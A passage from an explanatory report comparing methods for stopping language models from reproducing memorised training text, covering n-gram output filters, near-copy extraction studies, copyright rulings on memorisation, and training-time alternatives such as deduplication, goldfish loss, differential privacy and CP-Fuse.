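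MemFree met this target in only one of six comparisons, where its best scores were 3.18 for fluency and 0.37 for factual accuracy. The small openly licensed model scored 3.0 for fluency on its own, so strict filtering had removed most of the larger model's fluency advantage. The paper's own method, which keeps Llama's probabilities close to the small model's, scored 4.02 and 0.53 at the same level of protection.

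These figures don't show how much a typical filter would degrade a model's output. The researchers tried values of n from 3 to 10, and probably needed one of the smaller ones to meet the target. They also built the blocklist for each prompt from the most relevant passage in a collection. For the biographies that collection was Wikipedia, so the filter banned many of the natural ways to state the facts the test checked.

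Speed is a minor concern. In Wei and colleagues' tests, MemFree slowed the 7-billion-parameter model by 6 to 8% but the 70-billion-parameter model by only 1%, because each token takes far longer to compute in a larger model. *Anchored Decoding* found no measurable slowdown with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Text that ought to be repeated

Many users want exact repetition. A lawyer needs a statute's exact wording, a student may want a line from *Hamlet*, and a programmer often has to include a licence notice unaltered. Ippolito and colleagues' filter blocked parts of the names "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974" and "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", although a summary of a bill that amends either law has to name it.

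When a filter blocks verbatim text, a near-copy can be worse than a refusal. With Copilot's filter on, Ippolito and colleagues obtained a faulty copy of a common software licence notice, containing "redistribut" and stray capitals. Anyone may reproduce this notice, and a programmer would want to reproduce it correctly.

Boilerplate code, the standard lines that many programs need, raises the same difficulty. There may be only one sensible way to import a library or open a database connection, so thousands of public files contain the same lines, and a programmer who asks for them is not asking for anyone's original work.

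In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument for keeping quotation. They argue that a reader can check a verbatim quotation from a trusted source more easily than a paraphrase, and they train models to quote more, using a Bloom filter of 25-character strings. Zhang also led the work on BloomScrub, which uses the same kind of filter to remove quotations.

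Their method, Quote-Tuning, has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions.
2. A program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia. It then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to write the first kind of answer and less likely to write the second.

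In Llama 2 7B Chat, the average share of quoted strings rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. In the base version, which was trained to continue Wikipedia passages instead of answering questions, it rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The tuned chatbot's answers were slightly closer to the reference answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

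Zhang and colleagues also report better fluency, but this evidence is weaker. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to a language model, and a model that has memorised Wikipedia assigns high probability to quotations from it. Twenty-five characters is only about four words, so some of the extra "quotation" may be stock phrasing. The gain in truthfulness is better evidence, because the training did not directly reward true answers.

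A MemFree filter that listed Wikipedia would suppress the verbatim quotations from it that Quote-Tuning encourages. The two are compatible if the developer leaves Wikipedia off the list, as Ippolito and colleagues suggest. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend quoting only from trusted public sources. Quote-Tuning is therefore a good reason to choose the list carefully, but not to do without a filter.

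### Complaints about Google's recitation check

Developers who use Gemini have described several cases in which Google's check stopped a legitimate task:

- Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, was translating and adapting text from Halas's own website. Every source that the check cited was a page on that site.
- The poster of *Encountering the finishReason* was extracting text from documents with full permission to use them. Stating this in the prompt did not help.
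- The poster of *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* was asking about their own files. The same prompt failed every time, and one blocked reply used 584 tokens of reasoning without producing an answer.
- Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, had processed about 24,000 documents from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's website before the errors began. The check cited a patent application that Martin_Phee was not using.
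- A developer who replied in the thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* was asking for PHP code to work with a database.

These anecdotes don't show how often the check makes such mistakes, because people rarely post about requests that succeed. Some also concern models that Google has since replaced. They do show that the check can fail because a match with a web page doesn't establish who owns the text or whether the user supplied it.

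The usual advice also works poorly for these tasks. The replies to Halas and Martin_Phee recommend a higher temperature, which varies the model's wording. That may help with an essay, but it would make a transcription inaccurate.

MemFree would let such a transcription continue and change a word whenever the text matched the list, as it did with the hurricane report. This may be worse than an error code, which at least shows the developer that the output is incomplete. A filter meant only for memorised text could avoid many of these cases by permitting any n-gram that already appears in the user's prompt. This would not help with scanned pages, whose text reaches the filter only as the model writes it out.

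### Models fine-tuned on a narrow corpus

Someone who fine-tunes a model on one author's work or one company's documents usually wants it to pick up set phrases and habits of style. A filter that blocks text from those documents works against that goal. No published study appears to have measured how much fluency or style the model loses as a result.

There are two reasons to expect blocking to degrade a fine-tuned model's output more than a general model's. Fine-tuning makes the corpus's phrases more probable, so banning one shifts the distribution further. If a token's probability rises from 5% to 98%, the shift from banning it grows from 0.07 bits to 5.6. The fine-tuned model also writes about the same subjects in the same vocabulary as the listed text, so its output should match the list more often.

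CoTaEval provides the closest evidence, because its model was fine-tuned on news and its filter's blocklist included some of the same articles. Scores fell on articles outside the blocklist, which is consistent with the filter blocking language that news articles share. But Wei and colleagues tested factual answers, not whether the model could still write in CNN's style, and their filter used short n-grams (n = 6).

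Citation-blocking may interfere little with a model's answers when n is larger. Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a model on Dennett's works, and its answers shared only five strings of seven or more words with the corpus, so a filter with n = 10 would probably have intervened about five times at most. With n = 5 it would have intervened far more often, mostly on ordinary phrases.

Without training a model, a developer can estimate how much citation-blocking would reduce fluency and usefulness for a particular author. The developer would build the filter from most of the author's works, run the remaining works through it, and count the tokens it would have banned. If the filter often blocks the author's own writing in those remaining works, it will also interfere with a good imitation. The developer could then check which phrases were blocked and exempt titles, standard disclaimers and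 favourite expressions, while still blocking longer passages.

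## What does citation-blocking fail to stop?

A filter that blocks every listed run of ten tokens can still let most of a memorised paragraph reach the user, because the model can satisfy the filter by changing an occasional word.

### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues measured this in 2022 on the GPT-Neo models, which are small by today's standards. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, blocked listed 10-grams, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original using BLEU, a measure first developed to grade machine translation. In its standard form, BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-token runs that also occur in the original, so identical texts score 1.

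Without the filter, larger models produced text much closer to the original, but with it the average score stayed near 0.6 at every model size. The filter prevented a lot of copying but left considerable overlap. The average includes both passages the models had memorised well and passages they had barely memorised, so it doesn't show how many outputs a reader would recognise as copies.

A model that copies 50 tokens but changes every tenth one satisfies a ten-token filter, because no unchanged run is longer than nine tokens. Most of the text survives:

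| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs unchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 2 tokens | 49 | 40 | 82% |
| 3 tokens | 48 | 35 | 73% |
| 4 tokens | 47 | 30 | 64% |

The geometric mean of these shares is 0.76. Ippolito and colleagues counted a passage as approximately memorised if it scored above 0.75, so a copy changed just enough to pass the filter would still count as memorised.

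When they applied this rule to unfiltered models, they found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching had. They caution that the rule can miss some copies and wrongly count other passages as copies. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples, and a human judge might not regard every passage above it as a copy.

The changes that let text through were often trivial, such as a misspelling, different spacing or "&" for "and". Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, blocking raised the similarity to the original by more than 0.1, because the replacement token led the model back to the original text when it would otherwise have diverged.

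In 2022, GitHub Copilot's filter also let through altered copies of public code, both when researchers tried to get past it and when they simply gave Copilot the start of some widely copied text. GitHub now says the filter blocks near matches too, so the 2022 result does not measure the current product.

### How many near-copies a model can produce

Ippolito and colleagues looked at one output per prompt. In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues instead estimate the total probability that a model produces any close variant of a passage. They can't add up the probabilities of all the variants, since there are more than a trillion, so they search for the likeliest ones:

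1. The program gives the model the passage's true 50-token prefix and lists the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each of them with its own 40 most probable next tokens.
3. It repeats step 2 until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step it keeps all of them, up to 800.
4. It discards any continuation that is more than five token edits away from the true text, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

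The sum is a lower bound:

P(any near-copy | prefix) ≥ Σ P(v | prefix)

where v runs over the near-copies that the search found. Each one has an exactly known probability, so the sum can be too low if the search misses some near-copies, but it can't be too high.

Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples, or about 5,000 times as much computation as the search. The search works well because a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must consist mostly of the model's most likely token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, and 0.5¹⁰ is less than 0.1%, so the continuation can include at most nine such tokens among its 50. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

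Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the *Gatsby* quotation exactly and, according to the search, at least a 71.6% chance of producing it with five or fewer edits.

Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table shows the share of passages that greedy decoding reproduced, and the share that the search found to have a probability of at least 0.1%.

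| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed near zero, so the extra matches are not just predictable prose.

The gap was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 70B could produce 4,324 passages from the novel, each with a probability of at least 0.1%, but 1,606 of them reached that threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model could not produce the exact text, because at least one token was not among the 40 it was allowed to choose from at that point. A typical difference was a space after a dash. In the 7-billion-weight model, just 76 passages needed near-copies to reach the threshold.

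These models had no output filter, and a strict one would block many of their near-copies. Getting a 50-token passage past a filter that rejects any ten-token match takes at least five edits, so the filter would stop every near-copy with four edits or fewer, including those that differ only by a space. A filter that rejects only exact 50-token matches would let all of these near-copies through.

The results still matter for a strict filter because they show that a large model often gives substantial probability to several versions of the same passage, so when the filter bans one, another may be almost as likely. Cooper and colleagues note that their search works with other ways of picking tokens, so a developer could include the filter in the search and measure how much copying remains.

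### Facts too short to match

Private information often takes up only a few tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on notes that include "Maria Keller called from 555-0142 about her biopsy results". A user asks for her number, and the model replies, "You can reach Ms Keller on 555-0142." The reply reveals the number but shares no run of ten tokens with the note, so a filter that blocks ten-token matches would allow it. The filter would also allow "Maria Keller had a biopsy", which may be more sensitive than her number.

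Whether a filter catches a telephone number can depend on how the model splits digits into tokens. A ten-digit number takes ten tokens in Llama 2, which treats each digit separately, and four in a model that groups digits in threes. Even when the filter catches the number, it changes only the last token, so the user can still read the rest.

Blocking shorter n-grams would catch more disclosures of personal information, but it would also damage ordinary answers, as when a six-token filter turned $12,000 into "$12,00". Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that the line between memorising personal information and knowing common facts is blurred. A list of n-grams can't be used to separate the two, because it doesn't record which facts are private.

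### Translations, paraphrases and plots

A French translation of an English novel shares almost no n-grams with the original, so a filter that lists only the English text would not block it. But American copyright law expressly counts translations, abridgements and dramatisations as works based on the original, and the owner of the original normally controls them. A close paraphrase can also infringe, since courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Lemley and Cooper cite a 1947 ruling that infringement "is not confined to literal and exact repetition".

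A developer could list known translations of a book, but the model may produce a new one. Paraphrases are even harder to list. Ippolito and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because a more capable model can restate the same text in more styles.

Models can also reproduce a book's characters without its wording. Lemley and Cooper describe giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model's continuation did not match the book's wording, but it included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname. Neither was in the prompt, so the model had evidently learned something about the novel. An n-gram filter would not have blocked the continuation.

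Often there is no reason to block text that conveys a work's content without copying its wording. Copyright doesn't protect facts or general ideas, and a model that couldn't name a novel's hero would be less useful. But a detailed retelling of a plot can copy more than ideas, and deciding whether it does requires comparing the two stories, which a filter for matching text can't do.

### Text that is not on the list

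A filter can't block text that is missing from its blocklist. Developers sometimes leave text out deliberately, as Ippolito and colleagues did with rarer 10-grams to save space. Developers can also miss text by accident, for instance if they build the list from a newer version of the data than the one they trained on.

Sometimes the blocklist contains a slightly different edition from the one the model reproduces. Llama 3.1 70B wrote out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with American spellings, while the researchers' reference copy was British. The two texts still matched by 99.2%, so a filter built from the British edition with a ten-token minimum match would have blocked most of the book. A much longer minimum would have missed more of it, because each "mom" in place of "mum" breaks a match.

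Even a filter built from a complete list of the training data can miss text that a model reproduces. In the 2025 experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models wrote out texts after training only on scrambled versions of them. A filter built from the scrambled versions would not match long runs of the original text.

### What a blocked answer can reveal

Blocking a sentence can reveal that it is on the filter's blocklist. If a hospital puts its patient records on the blocklist and the filter stops the model from finishing a sentence about a named patient, the user has some evidence that the sentence is in the records.

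The strength of this evidence depends on how often the filter blocks text by mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a document is on the list, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of unlisted n-grams. After the filter blocks k different n-grams from the document, and if its mistakes are independent, the chance that the document is on the list becomes

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ᵏ)

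The probability that a text is on the blocklist is about 9% after one of its n-grams is blocked, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. A more accurate filter reveals more about the list, and with an exact index a single block proves that the n-gram is listed. Reducing false positives therefore improves the model's answers but makes the list somewhat less secret.

The calculation assumes that the user can tell when the filter has acted. An error message makes this obvious. MemFree's silent substitutions are harder to notice, though a strange word in the middle of a familiar sentence may reveal them.

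A filter that reveals which texts are on its blocklist is mostly harmless when the texts are public. It is sometimes useful, since an author may want to know whether a developer used their book. A match is also weaker evidence that a text was in the training data if the blocklist differs from that data, as Copilot's does. The risk is greatest for someone who fine-tunes a model on confidential documents and puts all of them on the blocklist.

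### The text stays in the weights

A filter leaves memorised text in the model's weights, so it protects that text only while the developer controls the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out, even if the developer published one alongside the weights. A thief who copied a company's private model would also have the memorised text without the filter, as do employees who run the model directly for testing.

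### Is a filtered model still a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of that work under American copyright law. On this view, a filter can prevent further copies in the output, but the model itself is still a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office has taken a similar position, although Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case in support.

Lemley and Cooper's more practical test is how easily a work can be extracted from the model. They base it on the legal definition of a copy as an object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. They think Llama 3.1 70B probably meets this definition for the first *Harry Potter* novel, because a short prompt makes it produce the whole book the same way every time. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract. Other works appear only once in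 thousands of attempts. For those, they compare the model to a set of ingredients and think a court would probably find no copy until the model generates one.

If a model contains a copy, the legal consequences don't depend on its output. Each duplicate of the model could infringe copyright, so companies that distribute their weights face more legal risk than companies that keep them private. A court could also order the model to be destroyed.

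Lemley and Cooper argue that filters could support a legal defence. Courts disregard trivial copying and consider how easily an observer could notice the copied work. If a product's safeguards make a memorised book very hard to extract, a court might treat the hidden copy as trivial. Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing law, and cite a study of past cases in which the triviality argument usually failed. The defence would also be weaker for a filter that stops exact copies but not near-copies, because the work would still be easy to obtain in substance. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

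In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine German songs. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the model had invented nearly all of them rather than regurgitated them, and that nobody could identify any stored record of the songs in the model's weights.

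LG München I held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that a court can establish memorisation by comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt. It found that the copy can be spread across the model's parameters and doesn't have to be a separate file. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because such simple prompts did not shift control to the user.

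The court's order forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models. It also forbids reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, including in adapted form. An exact-match filter would not fully satisfy the second requirement because it would miss adapted lyrics, and no output filter could satisfy the first because filtering leaves the model unchanged.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. The appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

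That article concerns a second ruling by the same Munich court, on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. PPC Land reports that GEMA needed 176 identical prompts to obtain a recognisable version of one song and 124 for another. The court still held that the model contained reproductions of the songs, but it rejected a separate claim that Suno had made them available on demand, because they were difficult to obtain. This ruling is not final either. In November 2025, by contrast, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

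American courts have considered outputs mainly when deciding whether training is fair use. PPC Land reports that the 2025 ruling for Anthropic treated training on books as transformative because no copies of the books appeared in the outputs, and that the case Meta won also involved no substantially similar outputs. An output filter can therefore help a developer defend its training as fair use. But Lemley and Cooper note that these cases did not address whether the model itself is a copy, so the rulings don't establish that a filter protects a developer from liability for text that remains in the weights.

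The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training and rejected the fair-use defence. It held that the case differed from the Anthropic and Meta rulings because Suno's model had produced recognisable copies.

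## How does citation-blocking compare with other ways to prevent regurgitation?

Citation-blocking leaves memorised text in a model's weights and checks the output for it. Some alternatives prevent the model from memorising the text, and others retrain a finished model to stop it reciting the text. A third group also works on the output, but does more than ban listed n-grams.

### Removing duplicates before training

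Models mostly memorise repeated text, so the simplest remedy is to delete the repeats. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. They also compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and the other on C4 without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. In a million samples from each, the second produced about a twentieth as much training text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports a tenfold reduction.

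Other tests found that deduplication helped less. Carlini and colleagues found that it reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of passages with more, probably because near-copies of very common text survive deduplication. Shilov and colleagues found that a tenth of the passages with 32 exact copies in the Pile also have more than 32 near-copies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile memorised only slightly less than the standard ones, perhaps because their training made one and a half passes through the deduplicated data.

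Fine-tuning often takes several epochs. In a small model, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate at which the model reproduced training text, however many copies of the text were in the data. If that pattern holds for fine-tuning, four epochs would produce about nine times as much regurgitation as one, which could cancel much of the gain from deduplication.

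### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the training loss:

loss = −(1 / |G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for about one token in every k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still receives the omitted tokens as input, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later reproduces the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and after a wrong guess the text usually diverges from the original.

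The gaps must fall in the same places in every copy, or the model will learn from one copy what another leaves out. Hans and colleagues use a hash function that turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and omit the next token if the number is below 1/k, so identical wording always has the same gaps. A near-copy with a change in those 13 tokens may have different gaps, so the model can still learn some of the omitted tokens.

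Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and guesses each omitted token with probability 0.95. With k = 3, its chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%, but its chance of reciting 50 tokens, the usual test length, is still 41%. If it guesses each omitted token with probability 0.5 instead, the chance of reciting 50 tokens drops to about one in 100,000. The method therefore protects distinctive prose better than predictable text.

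Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them word for word, and with the goldfish loss at k = 4 it memorised none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 50 copies of each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages into 20 billion tokens of training data. At k = 3 or 4, the model's continuations differed from the originals about as much as those of a model that was not trained on them.

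The main drawback of citation-blocking is extra training. At k = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The method also does not guarantee that a model won't regurgitate text, and it does not hide which documents the model was trained on. One standard test identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen ones.

The developers of *Apertus* used this loss to pretrain their models. In related experiments, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) set k to 50, which excluded 2% of tokens from the loss. After 128 exposures to a book passage, a standard 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a text reappears in the same order. The goldfish version scored below 0.4 and did about as well on benchmarks. But those tests used 500-token continuations. At k = 50, about 36% of 50-token passages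 contain no excluded token (0.98⁵⁰), so a model could still learn many shorter passages in full.

### Differential privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every example, shrinks those that exceed a set length, and adds random noise to the total. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, the method guarantees that

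P(outcome | D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome | D′) + δ

The outcome can be anything an observer might see, including the model writing a particular passage. The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference a record can make.

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a passage appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would almost never write the passage, VaultGemma's chance of writing it is at most about one in nine billion.

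The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, because VaultGemma's developers count every copy as a separate record. For c copies in separate sequences, the standard calculation replaces e^ε with e^(cε) and multiplies δ by (e^(cε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and seven copies raise the limit to about one in 48,000. At 13 copies the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer rules anything out. But in practice, Sinha and colleagues found no exact or approximate memorisation when they tested about a million training passages with 50-token prefixes and suffixes.

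VaultGemma's developers say it is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but leaves text memorised in pretraining unprotected. It can also remove much of what fine-tuning teaches. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining, then measured the share of correct claims in articles the model wrote on the same topics.

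| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, private fine-tuning kept about a fifth of the improvement at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. Neither privacy setting is strict, since e⁸ is about 3,000 and e¹⁶ is about 9 million. The method is also a poor fit for a small corpus because it needs a lot of data, and Ramesh and colleagues had to mix in 20,000 other articles to use it.

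Results on medical text were more favourable. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and then tried to extract patients' names. On one measure, differential privacy reduced the number of names extracted by more than 60%, the most of any method they tried, but its results varied widely between runs.

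### A penalty based on a second model

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to protect private records with smaller drawbacks. They split the fine-tuning data in half, train a reference model on one half and train the final model on the other. An extra loss term penalises the final model whenever it gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does. With medical records, for example, both models can learn how doctors write, but only one is trained on a given patient's diagnosis, so the penalty falls mainly on details like the diagnosis.

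Slack and Al Moubayed's n-gram penalty works similarly but compares the model with its original version, so it also discourages vocabulary that the whole corpus shares. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, TRAP brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, while differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Early stopping helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which make up most private information. However, TRAP's final model learns from only half of the records, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

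### Retraining a finished model

Deduplication, the goldfish loss and differential privacy come too late for a model that has already memorised a text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead train such a model to favour paraphrases:

1. They prompt the model with the openings of a million web documents and keep the 16,000 passages that it continues most accurately.
2. A larger model paraphrases each passage.
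3. Further training raises the probability of each paraphrase y relative to the memorised passage x.

The loss in step 3 is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y) / P₀(y)) − log(P(x) / P₀(x))])

P is the model in training, P₀ is the original model, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The share of extracts that Llama 3.1 8B continued closely fell from 15.6% to 1.6% for books and from 33.4% to 21.6% for web text. Neither test set was part of the training. But the model's ability to recite famous public-domain works on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%.

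A second version of ParaPO lets a system prompt switch copying on or off. In Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot built on Llama, it reduced close continuations of web text from 19.9% to 7.6% with copying off. Recitation of famous works barely changed with copying on, falling from 28.0% to 27.5%. This shows that ParaPO suppresses memorised text without erasing it.

*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) trains a model not to reproduce chosen passages verbatim. After every five tokens in a passage, it takes the model's ten most likely candidates for the next token, removes the top one, and trains the model to match what remains. For all other tokens, it trains the model to keep its original predictions. In tests on four models deliberately trained to memorise articles, the longest match with the articles fell from more than 360 words to four or five. Most benchmark scores changed by less than one point,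 though one of Qwen 2.5 7B's fell by about two.

Obliviate also suppresses memorised text. It preserves the model's predictions between the altered tokens, so someone who supplied the missing words could probably still obtain the rest. The length of the longest match is an incomplete measure, because changing every sixth token would shorten it even if the output remained a near-copy. Russinovich and Salem found that scores for overlapping word pairs fell too, which suggests that many outputs diverged further from the original.

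Unlearning is meant to remove all of a text's influence on a model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the text. This erases the text if no near-copies remain in the data, but it costs too much for most large models. Splitting the data among several smaller models reduces the cost, because the developer has to retrain only the one trained on the text.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, for example by training the model to make the text less probable. As with instruction tuning, a low score afterwards doesn't prove that the text is gone. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods on books. Both reduced close continuations from 15.6% to below 0.5%, but the rate for web text fell only to about 28%, and copying in creative writing hardly changed. In Wei and colleagues' CoTaEval tests, unlearning also removed much of the model's factual knowledge.

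### Other methods at the output

Zhang and colleagues compared BloomScrub, which rewrites copied passages in a finished answer, with MemFree on Llama 3.1 8B models fine-tuned on news articles. Without protection, about a fifth of the outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, and BloomScrub removed almost all of these quotations. On *New York Times* articles, the longest match with the true continuation fell from 126 words to 18 with MemFree and 11 with BloomScrub.

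With a stricter limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of BloomScrub's answers on those articles still contained a longer quotation. Refusing to give those answers reduced the figure to zero, but also lowered the average relevance score from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. Some long quotations are names that are hard to reword, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" in the study's other collection, which consists of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. BloomScrub's outputs differed more from the originals than MemFree's, but BloomScrub doesn't check for paraphrases.

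CP-Fuse combines two models trained on separate data. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, split a corpus so that no protected work appears in both halves, and fine-tune one model on each. At every step, they combine the two models' probabilities for the next token:

log P(t) = a × log P₁(t) + b × log P₂(t) + c

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program chooses new weights a and b at each step, giving less weight to whichever model assigned a higher probability to the text generated so far.

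Suppose the first model has memorised a sentence and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the second model gives that word 0.05 and nearly all the rest to another word. If CP-Fuse weights the two models equally, the memorised word still has a probability of about 0.7. As the output continues to follow the memorised sentence, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the second model, and the probability falls towards 0.05.

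Abad and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned for 50 epochs to make them regurgitate training data. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs, for one half of the data.

| Method | Python code | Maths abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| System prompt | 1,361 | 1,023 | 1,118 |
| MemFree, n = 10 | 165 | 111 | 64 |
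| Equal weights | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

MemFree's matches are longer than a ten-token ban should normally allow, possibly because the model produced the same characters using different tokens. A better implementation might narrow the gap with CP-Fuse, but CP-Fuse also did better on near-copies. A plagiarism detector for code scored MemFree's outputs 0.99 out of 1 and CP-Fuse's 0.03. CP-Fuse solved 47% of one set of programming problems, compared with 32% for MemFree, which sometimes changed a variable name and broke the program.

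CP-Fuse requires running two models, and it fails if both have memorised the same text. Both normally start from the same pretrained model, so CP-Fuse does little to prevent regurgitation of text memorised in pretraining.

Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it writes. Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, found that probes could detect when a model was reciting, and that they worked better on unfamiliar kinds of text than classifiers that read only the output. When a probe detects recitation, the system discards the answer and generates another. This could catch memorised text that isn't on any list, but it requires access to the model's internals.

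A system prompt is very easy to add, but it barely affected the heavily fine-tuned models in the table above. Trained refusals have a similar weakness, since further fine-tuning can undo them.

### The methods compared

"Untested" means that the studies described above report no test of that property.

| Method | Guarantee | Near-copies | Cost to quality | Training text needed | Survives later fine-tuning |
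|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | No listed n-gram, apart from variants in spelling or spacing | Lets many through | Small if n is large | List of n-grams | Yes, while switched on |
| Deduplication | None | Untested | Little or none | Yes | Untested |
| Goldfish loss | None | Few if k is 3 or 4 | Small, with more training | Yes | Untested |
| Differential privacy | Limits each record's effect | None found in VaultGemma | Large | Yes | Yes, unless the new data repeats the text |
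| TRAP | None | Untested | Small | Yes, in two halves | Untested |
| ParaPO | None | Reduced | Small, but loses quotations without the switch | Memorised samples | Untested |
| Obliviate | None | Reduced, some may remain | Usually under 1 point | Passages to suppress | Untested |
| Approximate unlearning | None | Reduced for chosen text | Small to large | Text to forget | Untested |
| BloomScrub | No long quotation, if it can refuse | Fewer than MemFree | Small | Bloom filter | Yes, while switched on |
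| CP-Fuse | None without separate data | Few | Little or none | Yes, in two halves | Untested |
| Activation probes | None | Untested | Untested | Examples of recitation | Untested |
| System prompt | None | Little effect | Small | No | Failed after heavy fine-tuning |

Differential privacy still holds after later training because the same privacy limit applies to anything computed from the model without reusing the private records.

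### Fine-tuning on a small corpus

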